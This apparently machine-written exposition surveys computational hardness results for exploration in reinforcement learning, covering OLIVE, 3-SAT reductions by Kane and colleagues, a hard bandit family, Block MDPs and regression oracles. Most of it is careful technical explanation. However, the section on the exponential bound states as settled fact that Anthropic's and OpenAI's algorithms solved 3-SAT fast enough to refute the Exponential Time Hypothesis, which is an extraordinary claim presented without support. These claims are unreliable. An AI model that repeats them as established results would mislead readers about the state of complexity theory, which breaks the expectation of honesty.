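In the tabular case, an agent could easily check the Bellman equation in each state separately. OLIVE checks only averages over the states that a policy visited, so an error of 0.3 in one state can cancel an error of $-0.3$ in another. The most optimistic function that OLIVE has not eliminated may be one whose errors cancel in every data set. To find it, the agent has to choose the actions and values for all states together. Dann and colleagues identify this joint optimisation as one source of the difficulty.

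Their proof constructs small decision processes in which finding OLIVE's next policy amounts to solving an NP-hard problem. In these constructions, OLIVE has exact averages and the errors must be exactly zero, as in the formula above. Dann and colleagues say they made these assumptions only to keep the constructions simple.

They then use this result to show that standard optimisation software cannot rescue OLIVE. In an oracle model, the agent can call certain subroutines at unit cost. They allow three:

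- classification, which finds the policy with the lowest total cost on a list of examples
- linear programming over value functions
- least-squares regression

In a tabular problem, all three subroutines run in polynomial time. Classification, for example, only requires adding up the costs of each action in each state and picking the action with the lowest total. If OLIVE needed only polynomially many calls to these subroutines, its step would take polynomial time in tabular problems, which would contradict the NP-hardness result unless P = NP.

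### A hard step does not make a hard problem

UCBVI can learn the small processes in this proof efficiently. The hard step is OLIVE's way of choosing the next policy, which a different algorithm can avoid. Dann and colleagues state that their result does not rule out efficient learning, even in the larger problems for which OLIVE was designed.

The same is true of linear bandits on a polytope, where the optimistic step is NP-hard with an ellipsoidal confidence set but fast with a flat-faced one. Calling optimistic methods for linear bandits "generally NP-hard", as *Geometry-Aware Bandit Algorithms* does, can obscure this difference. That paper cites Dani and colleagues among others, but one of the two algorithms in Dani and colleagues' paper is both optimistic and efficient on polytopes.

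| Problem | Optimistic method with a difficult step | Efficient alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bandit on a polytope | Ellipsoidal confidence set (NP-hard step) | Confidence set with flat faces, at a cost of $\sqrt{d}$ in regret |
| Tabular episodic process | OLIVE (NP-hard step) | UCBVI |
| Linear Bellman completeness | ELEANOR (no efficient implementation known) | Known only in special cases |

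Another option is to relax the optimisation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimistic Optimization*, still search for a policy and a model together, but they replace the confidence set with a penalty. Their agent maximises the policy's value in the model plus a multiple of the logarithm of the model's posterior probability, so it can choose an unlikely model if the predicted reward is high enough. They prove regret of order $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the models are linear in finitely many features. The algorithm requires the exact maximum, but finding it is still a non-convex problem in general. In practice they approximate it with gradient methods or by taking the best of several randomly drawn models. In simulations, their method was competitive with UCRL2.

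Whether linear Bellman completeness has a statistical-computational gap in general was still an open question in July 2026. Mhammedi and colleagues write that it appears to have one, because the known methods with polynomial sample complexity are intractable, and they give an efficient algorithm for deterministic transitions. A proof of the gap would have to rule out every fast algorithm, including those that do not use optimism, so showing that ELEANOR's optimisation is hard would not be enough.

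## Why some exploration problems have no fast algorithm

To prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm, computer scientists use a reduction, which turns any fast algorithm for the problem into a fast algorithm for another problem that they already have reason to think is hard. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first such proof for reinforcement learning with linear function approximation. The processes in their proof have linear optimal values. This condition is weaker than linear Bellman completeness, which restricts every linear value function, so the proof leaves open whether problems that satisfy linear Bellman completeness are also hard.

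### The theorem

The theorem covers decision processes with the following properties:

- Transitions are deterministic, rewards are random, and the agent has two actions in each state.
- The optimal values are linear in $d$ known features, with the same unknown weights for both functions: $V^*(s) = \theta^\top\psi(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a) = \theta^\top\psi(s,a)$.
- The horizon is at most proportional to $d$, but the number of states can be exponential in $d$.

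The agent has to find a policy whose value is within 1/4 of the best possible value. Unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm can do this in time polynomial in $d$ with a failure probability of at most 10%.

The agent can query any state and action, even without travelling to that state, and receive the next state, a sample of the reward and the features. Each query counts as one unit of computation time.

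In 2021, Du and colleagues gave an algorithm for processes with linear $V^*$ and $Q^*$ that needs only polynomially many samples, regardless of the number of states and actions. The class therefore has a statistical-computational gap if NP ≠ RP.

### Turning a formula into a decision process

The proof relies on the hardness of 3-SAT. The input to 3-SAT is a formula, which is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", each with three terms. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true term. Such a setting is called a satisfying assignment. Kane and colleagues use formulas that have at most one satisfying assignment. Let $v$ be the number of variables and $w^*$ the satisfying assignment, if there is one.

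The construction starts with a process that has three actions. Each state consists of an assignment $w$ to the formula's variables and the number of steps so far, $l$. At the start, every variable is false. Each action flips one of the three variables in the first clause that $w$ violates. The episode ends when the assignment satisfies the formula, or after $H$ steps.

Suppose the first violated clause is "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". Then $x_1$ and $x_2$ are false and $x_3$ is true. If the solution $w^*$ has $x_1$ true, $x_2$ false and $x_3$ true, flipping $x_1$ brings the agent closer to it, and flipping either of the others takes it further away. At least one action always brings the agent closer, because $w^*$ satisfies the clause and the current assignment $w$ does not, so they differ on at least one of its variables. An agent that always chose such an action would reach the solution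 within $v$ steps.

The agent receives a reward only at the end of the episode. The reward is 1 with probability

$$g(l,w) = \left(1 - \frac{l + \mathrm{dist}(w,w^*)}{H+v}\right)^r$$

and 0 otherwise, where $\mathrm{dist}(w,w^*)$ is the number of variables on which $w$ and $w^*$ differ. The proof sets $H = v^r$. With $v = 10$ and $r = 4$, the horizon is 10,000, and the chances of a reward are as follows:

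| How the episode ends | Steps | Wrong variables | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution found by the shortest route from ten wrong variables | 10 | 0 | 0.996 |
| Solution found late | 1,000 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Solution found very late | 5,000 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Time runs out | 10,000 | 1 | $6.5 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Time runs out | 10,000 | 5 | $6.2 \times 10^{-14}$ |

### Why the optimal values are linear

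Every step adds 1 to $l$. A correct flip reduces the distance by 1, so $l + \mathrm{dist}$ stays the same, while a wrong flip raises the sum by 2. The best policy therefore makes only correct flips, and the reward it expects at the end is already fixed by the current state:

$$V^*(s) = g(l,w).$$

To see that this is linear in suitable features, write "true" as $1$ and "false" as $-1$. The distance is then $(v - w^\top w^*)/2$, which is linear in $w^*$. The expression inside the power has the form $a + b\,w^\top w^*$, where $b = 1/(2(H+v))$ and $a$ depends only on $l$. With $r = 2$, the value is

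$$(a + b\,w^\top w^*)^2 = a^2 + 2ab\sum_i w_i\, w_i^* + b^2\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, w_i^* w_j^*.$$

Each term is the product of a factor the agent can compute from the state and a factor that depends only on the solution. The features are the computable factors $a^2$, $2ab\,w_i$ and $b^2 w_i w_j$, and the weights are the corresponding factors $1$, $w_i^*$ and $w_i^* w_j^*$. The same construction works for larger $r$, with products of up to $r$ variables and at most $2v^r$ features. Because transitions are deterministic, the value of an action is the value of the state it leads to, so $Q^*$ is linear as well.

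This is why the formula can have only one solution. If it had several, the value would depend on the distance to the nearest one, and the minimum of several distances does not generally expand into so few terms.

### From a fast learner to a fast solver

A fast learning algorithm for these processes could be used to decide whether a formula is satisfiable. The solver runs the algorithm on the formula's process and computes the answers to the algorithm's queries. The next states and features are easy to compute because they depend only on the formula. The reward after a failed episode depends on the unknown $w^*$, so the solver always returns zero for that reward. It outputs "yes" if the learned policy leads to a satisfying assignment and "no" otherwise.

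In the example, a failed episode gives a reward with probability below $10^{-12}$, so the chance that answering zero is wrong even once in a million failed episodes is less than one in a million. A good policy has to find the solution, because the optimal value is above 0.99 and a failed episode is worth almost nothing.

A formula with ten variables is easy to solve, since it has only 1,024 assignments to check, so the proof needs formulas of every size. It also sets $r$ to suit the learning algorithm. As $r$ rises, the number of features $d$ grows like $v^r$, while the chance of a reward for failure, at most $v^{-(r^2-r)}$, shrinks much faster. For an algorithm that takes $d^2$ steps, the proof uses $r = 16$. The algorithm then takes about $4v^{32}$ steps, and each failure is rewarded with probability at most $v^{-240}$. The resulting 3-SAT solver takes time of order $v^{80}$ at most, which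 is impractical but polynomial. A larger $r$ handles any higher fixed power of $d$.

The solver never outputs a false "yes", because it checks the assignment. Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1985 that a fast randomised solver for formulas with at most one solution would imply NP = RP.

Kane and colleagues reduce the number of actions from three to two by splitting each choice into two steps. The agent either flips the third variable or moves to an intermediate state, where it chooses which of the first two to flip. The values remain linear, and the number of features grows at most quadratically.

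### Few episodes, but a hard search

Data are not the obstacle in this game. Suppose a learner knows the rules but not the formula, and has unlimited computing time. When it meets a violated clause, the three actions reveal the clause's variables, and their current values reveal which terms are negated. The learner keeps a list of these clauses, finds an assignment that satisfies all of them, and steers towards it.

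As long as the agent meets only clauses on its list, some action always brings it closer to its target, so it either reaches the target within $v$ steps or meets a new clause. If it reaches a target that is not the solution, that target violates a clause not yet on the list. Every episode therefore finds either the solution or a new clause, and the number of clauses is only proportional to $v$. But to choose a target, the agent must find an assignment that satisfies the whole list, which is again 3-SAT.

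The proof depends on the reward being random. If a failed episode gave a reward of exactly $6.5 \times 10^{-13}$ instead of a tiny chance of a reward of 1, the agent could calculate its distance from the solution, and enough different failures would identify the solution. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that an existing method solves the problem in time of order $dH$ when both rewards and transitions are deterministic.

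### The exponential bound and its lost premise

The 2022 theorem rules out polynomial time but would allow an algorithm only slightly slower than that. The best known algorithms take time exponential in $d$ or in $\sqrt{H}$, whichever is smaller, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. In their 2023 paper, Kane and colleagues closed much of this gap. They proved that learning with three actions takes time exponential in

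$$\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/4}),$$

again apart from logarithmic factors. For processes with many more features than steps, they raised the bound to $\sqrt{H}$ in the exponent, which nearly matches the best known algorithm. The $d^{1/4}$ bound becomes large only when there are very many features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, $e^{d^{1/4}}$ is about 22,000 for 10,000 features and about $10^{43}$ for 100 million.

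The original game could not give such a bound because its rewards for failure are too large. An algorithm that plays long enough sees some of them and can learn from them. A reward that fell exponentially with the number of steps would stay hidden, but an exponential function does not expand into a small number of features.

The 2023 proof avoids this problem by dividing the game into rounds. In each round, the agent gets one chance to flip each variable. The final reward is a product with one factor per round, and each factor is a low-degree polynomial that falls as the agent flips more variables in that round. The best policy corrects the wrong variables it can still flip in the current round and the remaining ones in the next. The unknown solution therefore affects only two factors of the optimal value, which keeps the number of features small. An agent that fails to find the solution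 plays all the rounds. The main construction has about $v^3$ rounds, each with a factor of at most $1 - c/v^2$ for some constant $c$, so the product is exponentially small in $v$.

This works only if the agent has to flip many variables in every round. Otherwise it could leave the assignment unchanged and receive a large, informative reward. Kane and colleagues therefore use formulas in which each variable appears in only a few clauses and, if the formula has no solution, every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Until the agent has almost solved such a formula, enough clauses remain violated to force flips.

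The exponential bound assumes the randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT is deterministic, so it refutes this version too. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation that followed within a month. One bound in the 2022 paper also relies on this hypothesis, so both bounds now rest on a false assumption. The main theorem of the 2022 paper is unaffected because it assumes only NP ≠ RP.

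The reductions themselves are still valid, and a weaker assumption should be enough to recover the exponential bound. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time of about

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This is only slightly less than exponential. The learning bound already omits powers of logarithms in the exponent, so it would still follow if 3-SAT required time $2^{n/(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c$, which OpenAI's algorithm does not contradict. Even without an assumption about 3-SAT's exact running time, the 2023 construction rules out a polynomial-time learner if NP ≠ RP.

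### Requiring more values to be linear

The problem is hard when only the optimal values are assumed to be linear in the known features, but if the values of every policy are linear, an efficient algorithm exists for agents that can query a simulator. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, studied an intermediate case, in which the values are linear for every policy in a given set and the agent has to do nearly as well as the best policy in that set.

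They proved that this is NP-hard for a set of greedy policies, each of which picks the action with the highest score under some weighting of a second list of features. The reduction is simpler than the one above. The agent goes through the variables in order and sets each to true or false. At the end it receives the fraction of clauses that its assignment satisfies. In their example, the formula has two clauses:

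$$(x_1 \text{ or not } x_2 \text{ or } x_3) \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or } x_2 \text{ or not } x_3).$$

The assignments (false, true, false) and (true, false, true) each violate one clause and earn 1/2. All the others earn 1.

In this construction, the scores depend only on which variable comes next, so each policy in the set corresponds to one fixed assignment. Whether a clause is satisfied depends on at most three variables, so with $n$ variables, the values of all these policies are linear in about $n^3$ features. An agent that always came within 0.05 of the best policy would solve a version of 3-SAT that is NP-hard even to approximate.

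The problem is hard even though the rewards are not random, because no policy in the set is optimal from every state. In the example, the agent should make $x_3$ true after setting $x_1$ to false and $x_2$ to true, but it should make $x_3$ false after setting $x_1$ to true and $x_2$ to false. Each policy in the set gives $x_3$ the same value in both cases, so none is optimal in both. If the optimal values were linear too, the fast method for deterministic processes would apply.

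Karimi and Tan conclude that enlarging the policy set beyond the optimal policy does not remove the hardness. But the set in their greedy construction excludes the optimal policy, so the construction shows only that competing with the best policy in a restricted set can be hard, even when every policy in the set has linear values.

They also proved an exponential bound for softmax policies, which choose actions at random but favour those with higher scores. That bound relied on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its premise is no longer valid.

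### A bandit that two pulls can solve

Hardness can appear even without a sequence of states. Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, constructed a family of bandits in which two pulls are enough to identify the best arm, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it unless NP = RP. For formulas with $n$ variables, there are three types of arm:

- One hint arm pays between 1/4 and 1/2, and the digits of its reward spell out a formula.
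- Each of $2^n$ assignment arms stands for one way of setting the variables.
- Each of $2^n$ prize arms has a number. At most one of them pays 1, and the rest pay 0.

If prize arm number $c$ gives a reward of 1, the arm for the formula's first satisfying assignment gives a reward of $c/2^{n+1}$, and all other assignment arms give 0. If there is no prize, every arm except the hint arm gives 0.

A learner with unlimited computing time pulls the hint arm, reads the formula and finds its first satisfying assignment by exhaustive search. It then pulls the arm for that assignment and reads the number of the prize arm. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, or the arm for that assignment gives no reward, the hint arm is the best one.

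A fast learner would have to find the satisfying assignment quickly or guess the prize arm. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ possible prize arms, so it has almost no chance of guessing the right one. The proof uses an algorithm that runs the learner on a formula, returns zero for every pull except the hint, and checks whether any pulled arm corresponds to a satisfying assignment. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, a successful learner must pull such an arm with probability at least 1/2, so a fast one would put 3-SAT in RP.

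What makes this result surprising is how easy the usual subroutines are. Brukhim and colleagues show that each of these has a fast algorithm:

- Empirical risk minimisation, which here means finding a reward function in the family that fits all the data. If every pull except the hint has paid nothing, "no prize" fits, and there is no need to solve the formula.
- Online estimation, which means predicting the reward of each arm just before the learner pulls it. The total squared error stays below a constant, however many pulls there are.
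- Maximisation, which means finding the best arm for a given reward function. The function's description includes the number of the prize arm, if there is one.

An oracle for any of these tasks would therefore add nothing to what a fast algorithm can already do. The hard part is deciding which arm to pull to learn something.

Optimism does badly here even with unlimited computing time. An optimistic agent values every untried prize arm at 1, but the hint and assignment arms can give a reward of at most 1/2, so it tries the prize arms one by one. With 20 variables, it needs about half a million pulls on average to find a prize, though two pulls would have been enough to locate it.

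The construction relies on reading a noiseless reward to many digits, but Brukhim and colleagues say that a similar version works with ordinary noise. The number of pulls needed rises to about $n^2$, ignoring logarithms, and there is still no polynomial-time learner unless NP = RP.

### What worst-case hardness means in practice

Replacing optimism with another principle cannot avoid these bounds. OLIVE's hard step is specific to that algorithm, but the 2022 theorem covers every algorithm, including those without bonuses or confidence sets. A better way of reaching distant states would not help either, because the theorem holds even when the agent can query any state. An agent that must reach states by acting can do no better, since an agent with a simulator could imitate it.

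However, this worst-case theorem rules out only a fast algorithm that works on every process in the class, but not one that works on nearly all of those that arise in practice. The hard processes are also unusual. In the ten-variable example, the construction allows up to 20,000 features to describe a game with only 1,024 assignments, and the weights are products of the hidden variables. Engineers would not design features like these for a robot, and the proof gives no reason to expect a neural network to learn them.

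Although 3-SAT is NP-hard, programs based on conflict-driven clause learning, which records the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it, solve many large formulas from industry. Similarly, a worst-case hardness proof for linear values does not show that learning will fail on typical features.

The proofs help show which assumptions are too weak to guarantee fast learning. For example, when optimal values are linear, an algorithm can learn from few samples but may still need too much computation time. Kane and colleagues suggest also requiring a minimum gap between the value of the best action and the rest. This would exclude their own construction, where the gaps almost vanish near the end of a failing episode because the values are so small. Proving that typical problems are hard, not just the worst ones, takes stronger assumptions than NP ≠ RP, such as those used in cryptography.

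## Exploration compared with supervised learning

Supervised learning also works far better in practice than worst-case theory suggests. A supervised learner studies labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and predicts the labels of new ones. Theorists believe that no fast algorithm can do this for every function a neural network can represent, yet engineers routinely train networks that predict labels well. A sceptic can argue that gradient descent may likewise work for exploration in the decision processes people care about, despite the reduction from satisfiability.

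Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, assume that supervised learning is easy, since it works in practice, and ask whether exploration then becomes easy too. They give the learner an oracle for regression, the task of predicting a number from an input, and count each call to the oracle as one step. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time under this count is oracle-efficient. If exploration is still hard with the oracle, the success of neural networks at prediction gives little reason to expect exploration to be easy.

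In practice, an actual algorithm has to serve as the oracle. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that for linear models this is regularised least squares, which is reliable and takes little compute. For neural networks it is stochastic gradient descent, which often works but has no worst-case guarantee.

### Block MDPs

Suppose a robot with a camera moves among five rooms. It never receives the same image twice, because the light and the angle change, but every image shows exactly one room. Where the robot goes next depends only on the current room and the action, and the next image is a random view of the next room. This is a Block MDP whose hidden states are the rooms. The decoder, $\phi^*$, maps each image to its room. The robot does not know the decoder, but it knows a set $\Phi$ that contains it, such as all functions a network of a certain size can represent.

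With the decoder, the robot could replace each image with a room number and run UCBVI on a table with five states. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) learns such a decoder explicitly, under extra assumptions about the hidden states. OLIVE would need few episodes, since its bound depends on the size of $\Phi$ only through $\ln|\Phi|$, but its search through the candidates would take far too long.

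The regression oracle receives images $x$ with labels $y$ that are 0 or 1. The average label must depend only on the room, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = f(\phi^*(x))$ for some unknown function $f$. The oracle returns a predictor $R$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R(x) - f(\phi^*(x))\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

If the labels recorded whether each image showed the kitchen, the oracle would return a kitchen detector.

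### The missing labels

The robot gets no label for the room it is in. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) points out that if a simulator reveals the rooms during training, regression can learn the decoder. Otherwise the robot has to make its own labels. It could use rewards, but if the only reward comes after a long series of correct actions, every label is zero until the robot has explored enough to reach that reward.

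The robot's own actions are often better labels. Suppose turning left always leads to the kitchen and turning right always leads to the office. If the robot turns at random and labels each new image with the turn it took, a regression on these labels separates kitchen images from office images, even though the robot has no names for the rooms. Golowich and colleagues show that this idea gives an oracle-efficient algorithm whenever transitions are deterministic.

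Regression is enough in some other cases. Random actions explore well enough if episodes have only one step. A learner that starts with data covering every hidden state doesn't need to explore. *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes enough structure for clustering to recover the hidden states from data collected by random exploration. The agent can then pool the data from all images of the same state, which shrinks its exploration bonuses.

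Labelling by action fails in a simple guessing game. At each step, the agent sees an image with the result of a new coin toss hidden in it, then guesses heads or tails. The hidden state is the coin and the number of correct guesses so far, and the agent earns a reward only if every guess is right. An agent that can read the images always wins, while one that guesses at random wins a 20-round episode about once in a million attempts.

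Guessing heads and guessing tails are each right half the time, so the images that follow the two guesses show the same mix of hidden states. A regression therefore finds no relationship between the guesses and the images. The same is true of every fixed sequence of guesses. Only an agent whose guesses depend on the images can change the mix, and to do so it would already have to know how to infer the hidden states from them.

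### Learning Parities with Noise

Golowich and colleagues turn this intuition into a proof using Learning Parities with Noise (LPN), a standard problem in cryptography. The task is to find a secret string of $n$ bits. Each equation gives a random set of positions and the parity of the secret's bits there. The parity is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For the secret 1011, positions 1, 3 and 4 contain three ones, so their parity is 1.

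If every parity were correct, ordinary elimination would usually recover the secret from slightly more than $n$ equations. In LPN, each parity is wrong with probability $1/2 - \delta$. Elimination adds equations together, which compounds the errors. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) states that a sum of $t$ equations has a correlation of $(2\delta)^t$ with the truth. When 40% of parities are wrong, one equation has a correlation of 0.2, and a sum of ten has a correlation of about one in ten million.

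The BKW algorithm, named after Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, looks for short sums that isolate a single bit of the secret. According to *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026), the algorithm takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ at any fixed error rate below one half, which is only slightly faster than trying all $2^n$ secrets. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports that researchers widely conjecture that LPN is hard even when only about one parity in $\sqrt{n}$ is wrong.

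The proof needs a less common version of the assumption, in which the error rate is extremely close to one half, with $\delta = 2^{-n/\log\log n}$. About $n/\delta^2$ equations contain enough information to identify the secret, so the data required are polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$. The assumption is that the running time is not polynomial in these quantities, meaning that no algorithm finds the secret in time $2^{cn/\log\log n}$ for any constant $c$, even with a short hint that depends only on $n$. BKW takes time $2^{O(n/\log\log\log n)}$ here, and improving on it at such high error rates is a long-standing open problem.

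### Why exploring is noisier than predicting

A two-step process illustrates the main idea. The hidden state is a bit $b$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees an image and takes an action $a$, also 0 or 1. The hidden bit then becomes $b + a$, where $1 + 1 = 0$. To make the second bit 0 every time, the agent has to read $b$ from the first image.

Each image contains a random set of positions and one masked bit. The masked bit is the parity of the secret on those positions plus the hidden bit, flipped with probability $1/2 - \delta$. The image also contains an encrypted copy of the hidden bit, which anyone who knows the secret can decrypt.

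A regression learner's label carries information about the hidden bit, and adding the label to the masked bit cancels the hidden bit and leaves an ordinary LPN equation. An explorer has no label, but it has two images from the same episode and knows its own action. Adding the two masked bits and the action also cancels the hidden bit, but the resulting equation contains the errors of both images. The table shows the error rates for $\delta = 0.01$.

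| How the learner removes the hidden bit | Error rate of the resulting equation |
|---|---|
| Adds a label that is always right | 49% |
| Adds a label that is right 90% of the time | 49.2% |
| Adds the two images of an episode | 49.98% |

The explorer's advantage over a coin toss is one-fortieth that of a regression learner whose labels are right 90% of the time, so detecting it takes about 1,600 times as many equations.

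The proof must also rule out cleverer ways to use the two images. Suppose someone has an LPN equation with an error rate of 49.98%. The first image they show the explorer is a random set of positions and a random bit. To make the second, they add the equation and the explorer's action to the first. Golowich and colleagues prove that these two images have exactly the same joint distribution as real ones, though the encrypted copies need further equations. An explorer that succeeds can therefore help solve the noisier LPN problem. Once its policy usually makes the second bit 0, its actions label the first images, and the secret can be recovered from these easier equations.

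### The separation

The full theorem concerns reward-free exploration, in which the agent receives no rewards and has to find a policy cover, a set of policies that together reach every hidden state nearly as often as possible. Here, "nearly" means within a polynomial factor. Random actions already achieve this in a two-step process, so the theorem uses the guessing game, with images that hide the coins and the count in the same way.

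If exploration in this game cost only a polynomial factor more than regression, a solver for LPN with advantage $\delta$ would give one for advantage of about $\delta^2$ at little extra cost. Repeating the step would take it from $2^{-10}$ to about $2^{-20}$, $2^{-40}$ and so on, until the solver broke the LPN assumption. So for any constant $C$, there are Block MDPs in which exploration costs more than regression by a factor of at least

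$$(HAS \ln|\Phi|)^C,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $A$ the number of actions and $S$ the number of hidden states.

The theorem compares explorers with regression learners that use similar amounts of data. More exactly, no explorer can stay within such a factor of regression in both running time and number of samples. The regression learner also needs to succeed only on images generated by a process in the family, with labels that depend only on the hidden state.

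Regression is very slow in these processes, so the theorem does not rule out an exploration algorithm whose running time is the square of the regression learner's. The theorem also does not cover learning with rewards. The game has only about $(\log n)^{1/3}$ steps, which is fewer than three for a secret of a million bits, so an agent trying to maximize reward can find a good policy by brute force. The best result would be a process with polynomial-time regression and provably hard exploration, but Golowich and colleagues note that few rich sets of decoders have a polynomial-time regression algorithm.

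### An oracle that cannot help

A second theorem by Golowich and colleagues covers learning with rewards. The proof uses a long guessing game and disguises the hidden states with a pseudorandom permutation, a cipher whose output no fast algorithm can distinguish from random. It assumes that breaking the cipher takes time $2^{\ell^c}$ for $\ell$-bit keys and some constant $c > 0$, a common assumption in cryptography. Then, for some constant $c > 0$, any learner with a regression oracle needs either at least $2^{N^c}$ time or an oracle with error below $2^{-N^c}$, where $N = HAS\ln|\Phi|$.

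The oracle is useless because, for every data set that the learner can build, the best predictor is close to a constant. Rewards are almost always zero, actions carry no information about the hidden state, and no fast computation on the images produces an informative label. The learner could therefore replace the oracle with a program that returns the average label, and it would then have to break the cipher without help.

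The theorem shows that no efficient method can turn a regression oracle into a good policy for every Block MDP. It does not show that exploration is harder than regression, because in this game regression on true labels is as hard as exploration.

### Regression on pairs of images

Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, looked for the weakest oracle that would be enough. They call the task above one-context regression, because the predictor sees one image at a time. In two-context regression it sees two, and the average label depends on both hidden states:

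$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_1, x_2] = f(\phi^*(x_1), \phi^*(x_2)).$$

Two-context regression is enough for reward-free exploration in any Block MDP. The algorithm of Rohatgi and Foster adapts an earlier one called HOMER and works forward one step at a time. Suppose it already has policies that reach every room at step $h$. It then does the following:

1. For each action, it collects real pairs, made up of an image at step $h$ and the image that followed the action, and labels them 1.
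2. It makes false pairs by combining an image at step $h$ with a next image from a different episode, and labels them 0.
3. It trains a predictor to tell real pairs from false ones.
4. It groups the next images by their predictions and, for each group, learns a policy that reaches it as often as possible.

For example, suppose that moving forward from the hallway leads to the kitchen 80% of the time and to the office 20% of the time, while 40% of the next images in the false pairs show the kitchen and 60% show the office. For a hallway image followed by a kitchen image, the best prediction is $0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) \approx 0.67$. For a hallway image followed by an office image, it is $0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25$. All kitchen images get the same prediction, so the robot can group them without room labels. The robot may merge two rooms if they get the same predictions after every image and action. Merging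 them does no harm, since any policy that reaches one room as often as possible also reaches the other as often as possible.

Predicting whether two images belong together avoids the problem with the guessing game because the label depends on both hidden states and doesn't have to be informative about either image alone. *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (2023) had already explored Block MDPs by learning from pairs of images, but nobody had shown that some oracle of this kind was necessary.

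To prove that it is, Rohatgi and Foster turn a two-context regression problem into a two-step decision process. The agent sees $x_1$ and names a number $a$ between 0 and 1. It then sees $x_2$ with probability $1 - (a - y)^2$ and a blank screen otherwise. If the label $y$ is 1 and the agent names 0.8, it sees $x_2$ with probability 0.96. To reach the kitchen as often as possible, the agent has to predict the label well for pairs whose second image shows the kitchen. A policy cover contains a good policy for each room, and a one-context regression on $x_2$ learns which one to use.

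This direction requires the mild condition that two of the hidden states are always plainly visible, like the blank screen. It also requires a strong policy cover, which reaches each state with almost the highest possible probability. When the paper was written, it was still not known whether two-context regression is necessary for weaker covers or for learning with rewards.

### The benefit of resets

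An agent with resets can return to any image it has seen and try another action from there. Rohatgi and Foster prove that one-context regression is then enough for reward-free exploration in Block MDPs. The agent collects a set of reference images, returns to them many times and tries every action. It labels each next image by whether it came from a particular reference image and action. The predictor needs only the next image as input, because the reference image stays fixed.

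In ordinary episodes of the two-step process, the agent sees each first image only once, so the first hidden bit $b$ changes from one pair to the next. With resets, the agent can return to one first image and try both actions many times. This keeps $b$ constant, so the action reveals the second hidden bit up to an unknown flip that is the same in every trial. With $\delta = 0.01$, the error rate of the agent's equations falls from 49.98% to 49%, the same rate as with perfect labels.

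Most simulators can reset to a saved state, but a physical robot usually cannot return to exactly the same situation. A method that explores well in simulation may therefore depend on resets that the robot will not have. One-context regression may be slightly more than the agent needs, since Rohatgi and Foster proved only that a version with noiseless labels is necessary when resets are available.

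### Low-rank MDPs

A Block MDP requires the next image to be a random view of the next room, wherever the robot came from. In a real building, a robot that enters the kitchen from the hallway sees it from one side, and a robot that enters from the office sees it from the other. A low-rank MDP allows this. Its transition probabilities have the form

$$P(x' \mid x,a) = \phi(x,a)^\top\mu(x'),$$

as in a linear MDP, but the learner does not know the features $\phi$, only a set that contains them.

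The method with resets no longer works in low-rank MDPs, because it relies on comparing how likely an image is after different starting points. The result of this comparison is the same for every image of a given room in a Block MDP, but it can vary between those images in a low-rank MDP, and the regression oracle may be unable to represent that result.

Rohatgi and Foster prove that other methods face this obstacle too. In their construction, each observation is a list of $n$ numbers, and the hidden state depends on which side of an unknown plane the observation lies on. A polynomial-time algorithm exists for one-context regression here, but none exists for exploration, even with resets. At each step one action is correct, but no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the resulting observations from random noise, so the agent cannot tell whether it chose correctly.

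The proof assumes that continuous Learning With Errors, a relative of LPN that uses real numbers, is hard. This is true if ordinary Learning With Errors is hard, which in turn is true if finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems with special algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no faster attack, classical or quantum, on systems that use unstructured lattices, the kind this proof relies on.

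### Training networks in place of the oracle

Two oracle-efficient algorithms can require very different kinds of training. Two-context regression is ordinary supervised learning. A network predicts a label from two images, and gradient descent reduces its error. Several other algorithms for Block MDPs need a min-max oracle, which trains one network to represent the images and a second to find the labels that the first predicts worst. Golowich and colleagues point out that min-max problems have theoretical and practical difficulties that plain minimisation does not. For example, if the second network fails to find the worst labels, the first will seem better than it is.

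A second difference is that many earlier oracles are proper, meaning they must return a decoder from $\Phi$ and a value for each hidden state. Doing so is NP-hard for many sets of decoders. Rohatgi and Foster accept any accurate predictor, so the engineer can use whatever network architecture works best.

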